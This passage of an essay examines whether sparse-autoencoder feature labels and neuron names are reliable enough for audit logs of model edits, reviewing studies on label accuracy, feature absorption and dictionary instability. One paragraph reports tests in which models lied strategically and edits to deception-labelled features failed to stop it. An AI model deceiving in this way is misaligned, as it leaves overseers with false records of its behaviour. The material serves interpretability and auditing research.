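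Creativity produced the clearest mismatch. The researchers strengthened three features together, each at 0.3, with labels about creative expression, thinking "outside the box" and professional innovation. Five language models scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which were steered. The average score rose by 0.45 when the task was to improve a stapler, but fell by 0.23 when it was to list uses for a brick, a standard kind of creativity test. Both changes are small, but an entry reading "creativity, increased" would have been wrong for the brick task. Asking the model to reason before it answered raised the brick score by 1.52.

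Fan and colleagues also checked which features were active after steering in the two economic games, and found the steered feature at the top of the list. This check is useful to an auditor because it confirms that the edit took place, but the result would have been the same if the feature's label had been wrong. Fan and colleagues warn that features are not perfectly separated and that strong steering may activate others by accident.

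### How much of the argument the published account supports

The good-faith account is a research paper rather than an audit record, but it is more detailed than a log entry would be, so it is a fair test of the six premises above.

The "good-faith negotiation" example comes close to meeting the first criterion, exact identification. The model, layer, dictionary and feature number are all known, but the sign isn't consistent and the strength isn't listed beside the result, so an engineer can't be sure of repeating the right edit. Fan and colleagues do better, since their appendix lists the label, number and strength of the features they steered.

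The second premise, that the label is true, fails for the headline name. The longer label, which includes both good and bad faith, may well be true of the texts that activate the feature, but no prediction about the game follows from it. The histogram and the activating texts partly support the third premise, that the feature is one whole concept, but the account doesn't cover whether other features hold the rest of the concept. It contains almost nothing on the fourth premise, which concerns side effects. The check that "green" and "blue" still add up to nearly 100% shows that the edited model hasn't lost track of the game, but not whether it is still accurate, polite or safe in any other conversation.

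Independent testing, the fifth premise, is possible but harder than it looks. The author invites readers to try the feature in a browser, but according to Neuronpedia's *Llama3-8B-IT* page, the model cannot be run there, and the feature's own page displays no example texts. An auditor can instead download the dictionary. *Llama-3-8B SAEs (layer 25, Post-MLP Residual Stream)* (Han, 2024) provides it, along with loading instructions. The dictionary has 65,536 features and was trained on 500 million tokens of web text. With it and the open model, a competent engineer could settle the question of sign. Repeating the 70-billion-parameter study would be difficult for a different reason: the researchers steered the model through a programming interface that Goodfire has deprecated, along with its desktop interface.

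On the sixth, the account has an author and a purpose (to make agents more cooperative) but no standard, such as a threshold for success or failure. It would need a standard, a baseline and a corrected sign to be a complete audit record.

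## Whether the label is true of the feature

The label "good-faith negotiation" left out half of what its feature responds to, and it was a poor guide to what the feature does in a game. These are separate faults, because a label can be true of a feature in three ways:

- Input fit: passages that match the label make the feature active.
- Completeness: the label leaves out none of the passages that make the feature active.
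- Output fit: strengthening the feature puts more of the named thing into the model's text, and weakening it takes some out.

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 passages through a model to check a feature labelled "sycophantic praise". Fifty passages contain flattery, and the feature is active on 48 of them. It is also active on 72 passages without flattery, mostly adverts and sports reports full of exclamation marks. The auditor then subtracts the feature and compares 100 replies before and after. Replies that flatter the user fall from 30 to 28, while replies with an exclamation mark fall from 60 to 10.

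| Sense | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input fit | Flattering passages that activate the feature: 48 of 50 | 96% |
| Completeness | Activating passages that contain flattery: 48 of 120 | 40% |
| Output fit | Flattering replies that the edit removed: 2 of 30 | 7% |

A log entry could read "sycophantic praise, decreased" when the edit mainly removed exclamation marks. The label could still pass the usual tests. If the 20 passages that activate the feature most strongly all contain flattery, a judge model can easily distinguish them from 20 random passages on which the feature is inactive, because only 2 of the 880 inactive passages contain flattery.

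### Coffee, coffins and cameras

Real features have the same faults. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated Templeton and colleagues' main experiments on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. They used public dictionaries of about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, with labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

Ronge and colleagues' best case is a feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". In a sentence about a café, it is active on "coffee", "espresso" and related words, though not on technical ones such as "portafilter". It is also active on German and Japanese translations of the sentence. Its activation rises across test sentences in four grades of relevance, from quantum physics to a man sipping cappuccino. Without steering, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and with the feature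 steered at a strength of 2, it completed it with coffee. At −2, the model no longer gave "coffee" as the ending of a sentence about a Brazilian crop served at Swedish breakfasts.

Three more abstract features also did what their labels suggest. Strengthening one for regret and sadness turned an opening about summer into a sorrowful passage. Strengthening one for phrases such as "would have" filled factual answers with hypotheticals, and strengthening one for lists made the model describe photosynthesis in a list. So the basic method works on a second model, and some labels fit both the inputs that activate a feature and its effect on outputs.

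However, an engineer might struggle to repeat the edits, because the steering strength appears to multiply the feature's existing output in the main text but the feature's direction in the appendix. The first method would have no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive.

A feature in layer 29 has the shorter label "references to coffee", but it responds to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues steered it at −20 to weaken it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unsteered model wrote about a coffin, while the steered one avoided that word and used others such as "casket". If a funeral director's chatbot ran with this edit, nothing in the log would explain the missing word. Another feature, labelled as concerning Morocco, responds to "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals". Both labels have good input fit, but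 they omit some of what the features respond to, and the omitted part also affects the output.

The label "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" is incomplete in a way that matters more for safety. Its feature is active on "exposure" in a sentence about dangerous noise, but also in one about a photographer's camera settings. Weakening the feature at −10 removed the word from an answer about photography. In an answer about chemical experiments, it replaced advice to wear protective glasses with advice on pouring and mixing chemicals. Rewriting the label would help only if the label is badly written, and Ronge and colleagues can't say whether that is the cause, or whether the feature combines several concepts or the steering went wrong.

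Labels are also a poor way to choose between similar features. More than 150 features across the 32 layers have labels that mention coffee. Three of them share the exact label "references to coffee", yet they activate on different inputs and have different effects when steered. Layer 18 alone has five coffee features, perhaps because large dictionaries often split a concept into several features. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to suit each of the five labels, such as "WiFi" for the feature about cafés, and measured how strongly each feature activated on every list. If the labels were informative, each feature should have been the most active of the five on its own list. This happened for only two of the five lists, and chance alone would give one.

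Some features depend on neighbouring words in ways their labels don't describe. The feature labelled "References to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" is inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" or "drank", even if the drink is poison. Others are active almost everywhere, including one labelled as concerning climate change (about 97% of all tokens) and one labelled "references to accountability and oversight in institutional settings" (about 94%).

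Even when a label seems sound, the result depends on the steering strength. A tennis feature at strength 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the model did not choose tennis until the strength reached 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee made the model choose coffee at strength 5, but its first choice was tea at 6 and 8, and its grammar had begun to fail by 8. Strengthening a feature labelled as concerning pigeons, however, made the model name the American robin at every strength tested. The result also depends on the layer. Edits worked best in the middle layers, because edits in early layers tended to produce chaotic text and edits in late layers had little effect.

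These are all selected examples. Ronge and colleagues say they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so nobody can calculate an error rate from their paper. They argue that even a few easily found failures are cause for concern in a method meant for safety-critical use. This is a good argument against trusting labels without checking them, especially as the failures turned up in public dictionaries with ordinary prompts. But a regulator deciding how much checking to require also needs to know how often labels are wrong.

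### How often labels fail

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) took random samples of 1,000 features or neurons from single layers of several models and scored each label in four ways.

1. Clarity: a language model writes passages that fit the label, and the score compares the feature's activations on these with its activations on random passages.
2. Responsiveness: a judge model rates natural passages for the named concept, and the score compares activations on passages with and without it.
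3. Purity: the score is high if the strongest activations all come from passages that contain the concept.
4. Faithfulness: the score rises with the share of the model's continuations that contain the concept when the feature is strengthened.

Clarity and responsiveness measure input fit, purity measures completeness, and faithfulness measures output fit. The first two use the formula

G = |2·P(a > b) − 1|

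where a is the feature's activation on a passage with the concept and b its activation on a passage without it. If a is larger 80% of the time, G is 0.6, and if it is larger half the time, G is zero. Faithfulness is

F = max(R − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

where R₀ is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R is the share at whichever strength works best.

The table gives average scores for a dictionary of about 16,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

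| How the labels were made | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's published labels | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Activating passages, with improved prompts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Words the feature directly promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Better prompts improved every score except faithfulness. A faithfulness of 0.21 means that a concept that never appears with the feature off appears in about a fifth of continuations at the best strength. In another comparison in the paper, the first two sets of labels score 0.17. Some of these low scores may come from features that have little effect on anything, rather than from bad labels. The measure also counts only increases, so it would not test an entry such as "sycophantic praise, decreased".

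The same label can do well on one score and badly on another. One feature responds to the idiom of having something "under one's belt", but its label is just "belt". Its clarity is low because passages written to fit that label don't activate it strongly. Its responsiveness and purity are high because the natural passages that activate it do contain the word "belt". Developers often score labels by how well they predict activations, so Puri and colleagues also looked at the 10% of neurons in Llama 3.1 whose labels did this best. These neurons had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the average neuron, and their purity was worse. An auditor who picked the labels with the best prediction scores would therefore not have ended up with more complete labels.

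The clarity of Neuronpedia's labels fell from 0.43 in a dictionary of about 16,000 features to 0.29 in one of about 65,000. Puri and colleagues suggest that finer features are harder to describe precisely.

Most labels are based only on the passages that activate a feature, so unsurprisingly they do worse on outputs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two other kinds of evidence in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One is a list of the words that a feature's direction most directly promotes or suppresses, like the list Neuronpedia gives for the good-faith feature. The other is a list of the words that become more or less likely when the feature is strengthened on 32 random prompts. GPT-4o mini turned each list into a label.

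Every label went through an input test and an output test. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, a judge model read the label and had to pick which of three sets of text came from steering the feature. The other two came from steering random features, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

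Labels based on activating passages usually did better on the input test, and labels based on promoted words did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining all three kinds of evidence gave the best results on both tests in most cases. But even the best labels passed the output test only about 66% of the time for features in the residual stream, and 45% to 50% for features in the output of individual layers. The output test is fairly easy, since the judge only has to tell one feature's effects from the effects of two random features.

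Gur-Arieh and colleagues then compared input-based and output-based labels by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For another 46, one label was broader than the other or the two described different aspects that made sense together. One feature, for example, is active in passages about business competition and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". For the remaining 13, the two labels had no clear relation. A log has room for one short name, which for features like these would mislead readers about either the inputs or the outputs.

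In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had people judge the labels. They built a tool for inspecting features, and three interpretability researchers used it on a dictionary of 16,384 features for Google's Gemma-2-9b. Three language models had each supplied a label for every feature, and every label had three automatic scores. Each researcher classified roughly 100 features in about two hours, mostly by reading the passages that activate them. A classifier then extended those judgements to the remaining features.

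By this count, the labels explained 45% to 51% of features well. Another 43% to 46% were "noisy", meaning that the passages that activate them have no common pattern. No label can be true of such a feature. Most of the other features had a pattern in wording or context that their labels didn't describe.

These percentages are rough. On a reference set of 233 features, the researchers' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect, while the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The set contains many ambiguous features, which makes the classifier look worse than it would on the whole dictionary. One of the paper's authors compiled the set with help from Claude Opus 4.8, so it is not an independent standard.

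Kim and colleagues note that automatic scores can disagree about the same label, but they don't report how often. They do compare the scores with human judgement. With default score thresholds alone, 58% of the noisy features in the reference set passed as well explained, and only 10% were identified as noisy. Researchers identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features, depending on the session. They also accepted fewer of the well-explained features than the scores did, 55% to 75% compared with 84%. Wrongly rejecting a good label gives an auditor some extra work, while wrongly accepting a bad one leaves a false entry in the log.

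Human checking also takes less time than it might seem, because a developer needs to check only the features it edits. The reference set took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature, so one person could check the labels behind 100 edits in about three and a half hours. However, seeing the label before reading the passages can bias the checker, and anyone who starts from a change log has already seen the label. One of the three researchers read the suggested descriptions first and later reversed three judgements, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first answer one sees.

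### What a good score proves

A good score is evidence for a label only if a worthless feature would score lower. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, so the model could write only gibberish, and trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. They labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored each label by how well a judge model could use it to tell whether the highlighted words in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

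In the larger models, the labels scored about as well whether the weights were random or trained. Scores fell to near chance only in a control experiment that replaced each word with different random numbers every time it appeared.

The control suggests an explanation. Even a random network gives the word "coffee" the same starting vector each time it appears, so an autoencoder can find a direction for it, and "the word coffee" is a true label for that direction. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to respond to only one or a few words at any depth, while features from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers. The researchers offer toy models of how random networks could preserve or create this kind of structure, but they do not establish the cause.

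Labels in the random models can accurately describe the inputs that activate their features. But such a model writes only noise, so strengthening a "coffee" feature can't make it write about coffee, and the label's good score doesn't show this.

Random versions of the smallest models, however, scored clearly lower than trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference for their single-layer model. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores don't prove that autoencoders have found something of interest in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing of interest there.

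*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result when part of the autoencoder is random. In one version, the feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values while the rest of the autoencoder trained normally. Its labels scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. Features in these partly frozen autoencoders received labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". A compliance officer would welcome a label like that in a log, but could not tell from a good score whether training had done much to shape the feature's direction.

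Ronge and colleagues observe that Templeton and colleagues' own data support the same conclusion. How active a feature was predicted the effect of removing it much less well than an estimate based on the feature's contribution to the output. Most automatic labels are based on how active a feature is.

A false label could do the most harm when it concerns deception. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) describes tests in which models lied strategically, and editing features labelled as concerning deception failed to prevent it. The paper suggests that automatic labelling may not capture the patterns involved in deception, or that lying may arise from computations spread so widely that no single feature corresponds to it. It is also possible that the features were relevant but the edits used the wrong strength or layer. The paper calls these observations preliminary, and in a separate test on insider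 trading, features did show some clear differences between cases. Still, a regulator who read "deception, suppressed" in a log of those edits would have wrongly believed that the model had stopped lying.

### Better ways to write labels

One response is to stop asking a language model what a feature means and match features to descriptions that people have already written. *Steering LLMs?* does this with posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". The method treats each feature as a detector that goes off when the feature is active on a large enough share of a post. It then looks for the tag that best matches the posts where this happens, using the score

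S = 2·TP / (2·TP + k·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts that have the tag and set off the detector, FP is the number that set it off without the tag, and FN is the number that have the tag but don't set it off. The weight k depends on how common the tag is. At the paper's settings, k is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts and about 53 for a tag on 5%, so the score heavily penalises a feature that also responds to posts without the tag.

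The "sycophantic praise" example shows how strict this is. The label has 48 true positives, 72 false positives and 2 false negatives. It scores 0.56 with k = 1, which gives the ordinary version of the score. With k = 53 it scores about 0.02 and would have no chance of being selected.

The method next filters out features that seem to have little effect on the output and keeps the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features made the named topic appear in the text almost as reliably as asking for it in a prompt. Randomly chosen features with Neuronpedia's labels did much worse. The improvement also held in a layer that was not used to tune the method. Most importantly for premise 2, removing the filter for output effects made only a modest difference, so a strict enough match on inputs predicted the outputs fairly well.

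This is the best evidence that a label can be true in all three senses, but it covers only a few of the about 131,000 features in each dictionary. The selected features also steered better than random ones under their old Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain came from choosing better features rather than from naming them better. The researchers could not steer Llama 3.1 well with the same method. Stack Exchange users tag posts by topic, so a developer who wanted a reliable label for flattery or deception would first need many texts that people had marked for it.

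The examples also show that a topic label doesn't specify how strengthening the feature will change an answer. With the "alcohol" feature strengthened, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned the user about excessive drinking. With the "ornithology" feature strengthened, it wrote a biography of Walt Disney as a bird. The judge model scored that answer zero on whether it included the concept, so automatic scores can understate output fit as well as overstate it.

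*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces free description with a small formal language. A label in this language has to specify whether a feature responds to an exact string, the forms of one word or a category of meaning, and it can add a context such as politics. Someone labelling the "coffin" feature would therefore have to choose between the string "coff" and the category of coffee, a distinction missing from the label "references to coffee".

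The structured labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones on the usual tests, and much shorter than those from one of the two standard methods. When Boggust and colleagues repeatedly labelled the same features from different samples of text, the structured labels were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0.0% for the two standard methods. This consistency would help anyone searching a log, although the wording would still differ about two times in three.

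In a study with 24 AI experts, participants read a label and wrote phrases that should or should not activate the feature. On 9 of 12 features, they did at least as well with structured labels as with the other format. The researchers had chosen features whose labels were accurate in both formats, so the study shows that people understand structured labels but doesn't show that these labels are more often true. Structured labels can also mislead because they are short. For example, the category "musician" described a feature that responds to famous names such as Taylor Swift, and a reader could wrongly expect it to respond to "guitarist". Boggust and colleagues say their structured language does not solve the problem of features with several unrelated meanings.

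These repairs make premise 2 achievable for a small number of carefully chosen features, but not for a whole dictionary. The earlier calculation assumed that premises 2, 3 and 4 each hold for 90% of edits. If premise 2 held for half of them, roughly the share of well-explained features in the Gemma dictionary, all three would hold for about 41%. Developers don't choose features at random, so the labels in a real log should be true more often than that, and checking each label against passages that activate its feature would improve them further.

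Output fit is harder to ensure because it depends on the edit as well as the feature. The label on the coffee-and-health feature described the model's output fairly well at strength 5 but not at strength 6, so a developer who changes the strength has to retest the label.

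## Whether one feature is one concept

A record can mislead even when its label is accurate, because the feature may hold several concepts or only part of one. This matters most when a developer removes a feature. A developer who reports "We removed the flattery feature" has deleted one direction, but a regulator will probably conclude that the model can no longer flatter. That conclusion depends on premise 3, that the feature is one whole concept.

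The boundary between concepts is partly a matter of choice. Barez and colleagues require only that a concept be recognisable as the same information in different contexts, and they include concepts that people would not readily understand. An audit can take the boundary from the wording of the log.

### How features and concepts come apart

Some features combine several concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) describes training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a first one to see whether they break down further, and many did. A feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A developer who wrote "we removed the Einstein feature" would be correct, but the edit would also have removed some of the model's representation of Germany wherever the feature was active.

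A concept can also be split across several features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always known. In one dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". If a developer removed only the first and logged it as "starts with L", the model would still have the second. Chanin and colleagues don't consider such splits a serious problem, because both halves are easy to recognise, but a developer still has to look for the other half.

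Absorption is harder to notice. Here a general feature is inactive on some cases that it ought to cover, because a more specific feature has taken them over. The training loss rewards this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction t, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. On the word "short", the activations are s + t. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs both features at a value of 1, so the sparsity term of the loss is

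λ · (1 + 1) = 2λ

If the "short" feature points along s + t instead, it can rebuild the same activations alone, at a cost of

λ · ‖s + t‖ = λ · √2 ≈ 1.41λ

Both versions are perfectly accurate, so training favours the one with fewer active features, in which the "starts with S" feature is at zero on the word "short". Removing that feature therefore doesn't change how the model processes "short".

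Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B. One feature looked like a good detector of words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", but its activation was about five times the general feature's usual value, so it contributed a similar amount of the concept. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" component out of that feature, removing it no longer had a significant effect.

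Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not prevent it. A flattery feature could likewise be inactive on praise for users' poems if the dictionary had a separate feature for such praise. The developer would truthfully record that the flattery feature was gone, but the chatbot would still praise users' poems.

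Finally, the dictionary may have no feature for the concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives an example from two dictionaries for the same layer of Pythia 160M. One has a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scores 0.865 out of 1. The best match in the other dictionary is an almost entirely unrelated feature for characters inside longer words. A developer with the second dictionary could not write "we removed feature X" for this concept, and might edit a loosely related feature instead. An auditor who searched that dictionary could wrongly conclude that the model lacked the concept.

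Sometimes a concept is represented by two features together and by neither alone. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines tokens on which two features are both active. For one pair, these tokens were verbs meaning add, insert, attach or delete, in several languages, and a description of the group scored 0.97 for accuracy on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Removing both features would remove that concept and everything else either feature does.

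### Why two dictionaries disagree

Many different sets of features give a similarly low loss, so an autoencoder's random starting values affect which set it learns. To measure this effect, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the starting values. They then paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, choosing the pairing that made the features' directions as similar as possible overall.

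Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared between two dictionaries if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched those of the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Only 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features in each dictionary, and 42% for Pythia 160M, with about 33,000. Even when they trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had good labels, so a sensible label doesn't guarantee that another dictionary will contain the feature.

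These figures depend on the design of the autoencoder. Most autoencoders in the study were the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of the highest values for each token. Those trained with a penalty on large values, as in the loss formula above, agreed more with each other.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report better agreement on GPT-2, an older and smaller model. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders of 16,384 features each. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8%.

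Removing stable features also damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more unstable features because those are active less often. The labels of unstable features often referred to fragments of words, while those of stable features more often described phrases and broader groups of meaning. This is encouraging for audits, because a developer who wants to change the model's behaviour has more reason to edit a stable feature than an unstable one.

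Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features come from concepts crowded into a few dimensions. In a simulation, they gave 80 concepts independent directions and placed another 20 in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, while features for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many sets of directions describe a plane equally well, and different runs found different sets. The plane is a real part of the model, but the individual features are only one of many ways to divide it. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

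The features a dictionary learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The dictionaries trained on less data reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations nearly as well. But in one common design, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a strict match in the 500-million-token dictionary, and 29% of those learned from 50 million did. Good scores for a dictionary as a whole therefore don't show that its individual features are reproducible. Looser matches could be badly wrong. One paired a feature for medical words, particularly about cancer, with a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

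*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* makes the best case that dictionaries are converging on a common set of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) suppose that a model's activations are sums of at most K "atomic" features from a fixed set. They prove that, if inputs combine these features richly enough, any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least 2K features at once. They give the example of someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins one word for the pair. The word is convenient for that scene, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalk-tree" and "no-sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better.

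The theory predicts that larger dictionaries will recover more of the same features, starting with the most common. In tests, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,000. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Some broad features split as the dictionary grew but came back when it grew further, which suggests that splitting may be partly a problem of dictionary size.

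Peng and colleagues tested embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for uses such as search, so their results may not carry over to chatbots. The results also seem to conflict with those of Paulo and Belrose, who found that larger dictionaries overlap less from run to run. Both findings could hold if a core of common features persists at every size while a growing number of rare ones differ between runs.

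### What an auditor can learn from a second dictionary

Suppose a developer has edited ten features of Llama 3 8B, and an auditor trains a new dictionary to look for them. If the ten are typical of the dictionary in Paulo and Belrose's test, the auditor should expect to find about three. Failing to find the other seven would not be evidence that the developer had invented them or labelled them dishonestly. The auditor also couldn't safely substitute the nearest feature for each, because it might represent a different concept, as in the match between cancer and mathematics.

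To repeat an edit, the auditor needs the developer's dictionary, or at least the list of numbers that makes up the feature's direction. A feature number alone is useless with any other dictionary, including one the developer trains later for the same model. So a company that replaces its dictionary has to keep the old one as long as anyone might need to check the old log.

A second dictionary is still a useful test of whether the feature is more than a product of one training run. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, automatic labels could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found with other models, but the share of stable features collapsed. An auditor who finds the developer's feature again in several new dictionaries therefore has evidence, which a label score can't provide, that the direction reflects something in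 the model. The feature could still be a compound or have gaps.

### Would naming neurons solve the problem?

Neurons are parts of the model itself, so two people with the same weights have the same neurons. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) doesn't argue that either neurons or learned features are the better unit, but it lists three advantages of reading neurons directly instead of using a second trained model. There is no trained component between the researcher and the neurons, researchers can remove the neurons they identify to test what those neurons do, and they can repeat the reading on a later version of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the third advantage to compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also found that steering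 a model with neurons works about as well as steering it with trained methods.

Researchers had given up on neurons because so many seemed polysemantic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) still described dividing a network into its neurons as the naive approach. Several results have since challenged that view.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many units a model needs for one task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". They kept the units with the largest estimated effects, set all the others to their average values, and measured

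faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one when it runs with the kept units, with none, or in full. About 200 neurons brought faithfulness close to 1, which is about as few units as autoencoder features require. Part of the improvement came from measuring neurons directly. Earlier comparisons had used the layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together, and circuits there need about 100 times as many units.

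When the researchers averaged out only those 200 neurons, the model's preference for the right verb almost disappeared. A developer could therefore remove this ability by targeting named neurons, but the log entry would have to list about 200 of them for one rule of grammar. The result shows only that a small number of neurons is enough for this task, and each of them could also affect other tasks.

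Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the other 2% to 4%. These figures come from preliminary audits, and they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

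Cammarata argues that neurons which look like arbitrary mixtures have usually developed in small steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". That history explains the mixture, but a regulator who read in a log that the "iy" feature had been removed would not expect the model to get worse at answering questions about home repairs.

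Counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately also makes neurons seem closer to single concepts than they would in a log of changes. The two signs can have different functions, and setting the neuron to zero removes both. To remove only one, a developer would have to limit the edit to that sign and record the restriction.

Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata, found that most neurons in another Qwen model have either a single role or one whose effects far outweigh those of the others. They concede that some are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron associated with Colorado that has a rare second role related to tornadoes. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

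In Part 1 of their work, Shone and Dunlap sampled what neurons add to the model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is strong evidence against that kind of compound, but a neuron can still serve unrelated concepts at different times. For example, the neuron that promotes "John" adds the same name for the password-cracking program and for the Gospel, so it passes this test, yet removing it to hinder hackers could also affect answers about the Bible. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

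Naming neurons would therefore solve the identity problem. "Layer 28, neuron 2760" means the same thing to the developer, the auditor and anyone else with the weights, and nobody has to keep a dictionary. Absorption should also be less of a problem, since it arises from the autoencoder's sparsity penalty, which ordinary models train without. But concepts would still be spread over many units, probably more than with features. By inneratom-ai's measurements, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, across all its layers. Naming neurons would also leave out the attention heads, which move information between tokens. Sharkey and colleagues report that these are polysemantic too.

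The recent neuron studies mostly concern open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished designs, though at least some of the work probably transfers. This is a serious gap for regulators, since those are the models most people use.

### Models with named concepts built in

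Another approach is to choose the concepts before training. In a concept-bottleneck model, the network first estimates a set of concepts chosen by people, then computes its answer from those estimates. Sharkey and colleagues list this design under interpretability by design. Guide Labs builds language models with named concepts. In such a model, the unit for flattery is part of the network and has had that name from the start, so there is no second dictionary that might give a different feature for it.

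Training still can't guarantee that the unit represents the whole concept and nothing else. It teaches the unit to match examples that someone has marked as flattery, so the unit may also pick up whatever else those examples share. No list of concepts covers everything in ordinary language, so a general-purpose model must also represent what the list leaves out. If that part of the network learns about flattery too, setting the named unit to zero will leave some flattery behind. People outside the company that sells a model should test whether this happens. In principle, they can do so simply by setting the unit to zero and looking for the concept in what remains.

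### How far premise 3 holds

Premise 3 is false as a general statement about the features of today's dictionaries. Many features, and apparently most neurons, do have one main meaning, so a developer can often find a unit that contains little besides the concept in its label. Finding a unit that contains all of the concept is much harder, because splitting, absorption and missing features leave part of it somewhere else.

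This matters more when removing a feature than when adding one. Adding a feature affects every token equally, so it makes little difference whether other features hold the rest of the concept. Removing a feature can have no effect where another feature has absorbed the concept. In the earlier example, removal leaves "short" at s + t. Subtracting a fixed amount of s gives t, as intended, but also pushes every word that doesn't start with S away from the s direction.

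An auditor can therefore trust an entry that reads "flattery, increased" more than one that reads "flattery, removed". Before accepting the second, the auditor should look for flattery in the edited model with a tool that doesn't rely on the same dictionary, such as a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples). In Chanin and colleagues' tests, no autoencoder feature detected first letters as well as such probes did, so a probe could find some of what a removed feature had missed.

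## Whether the edit does only what its label says

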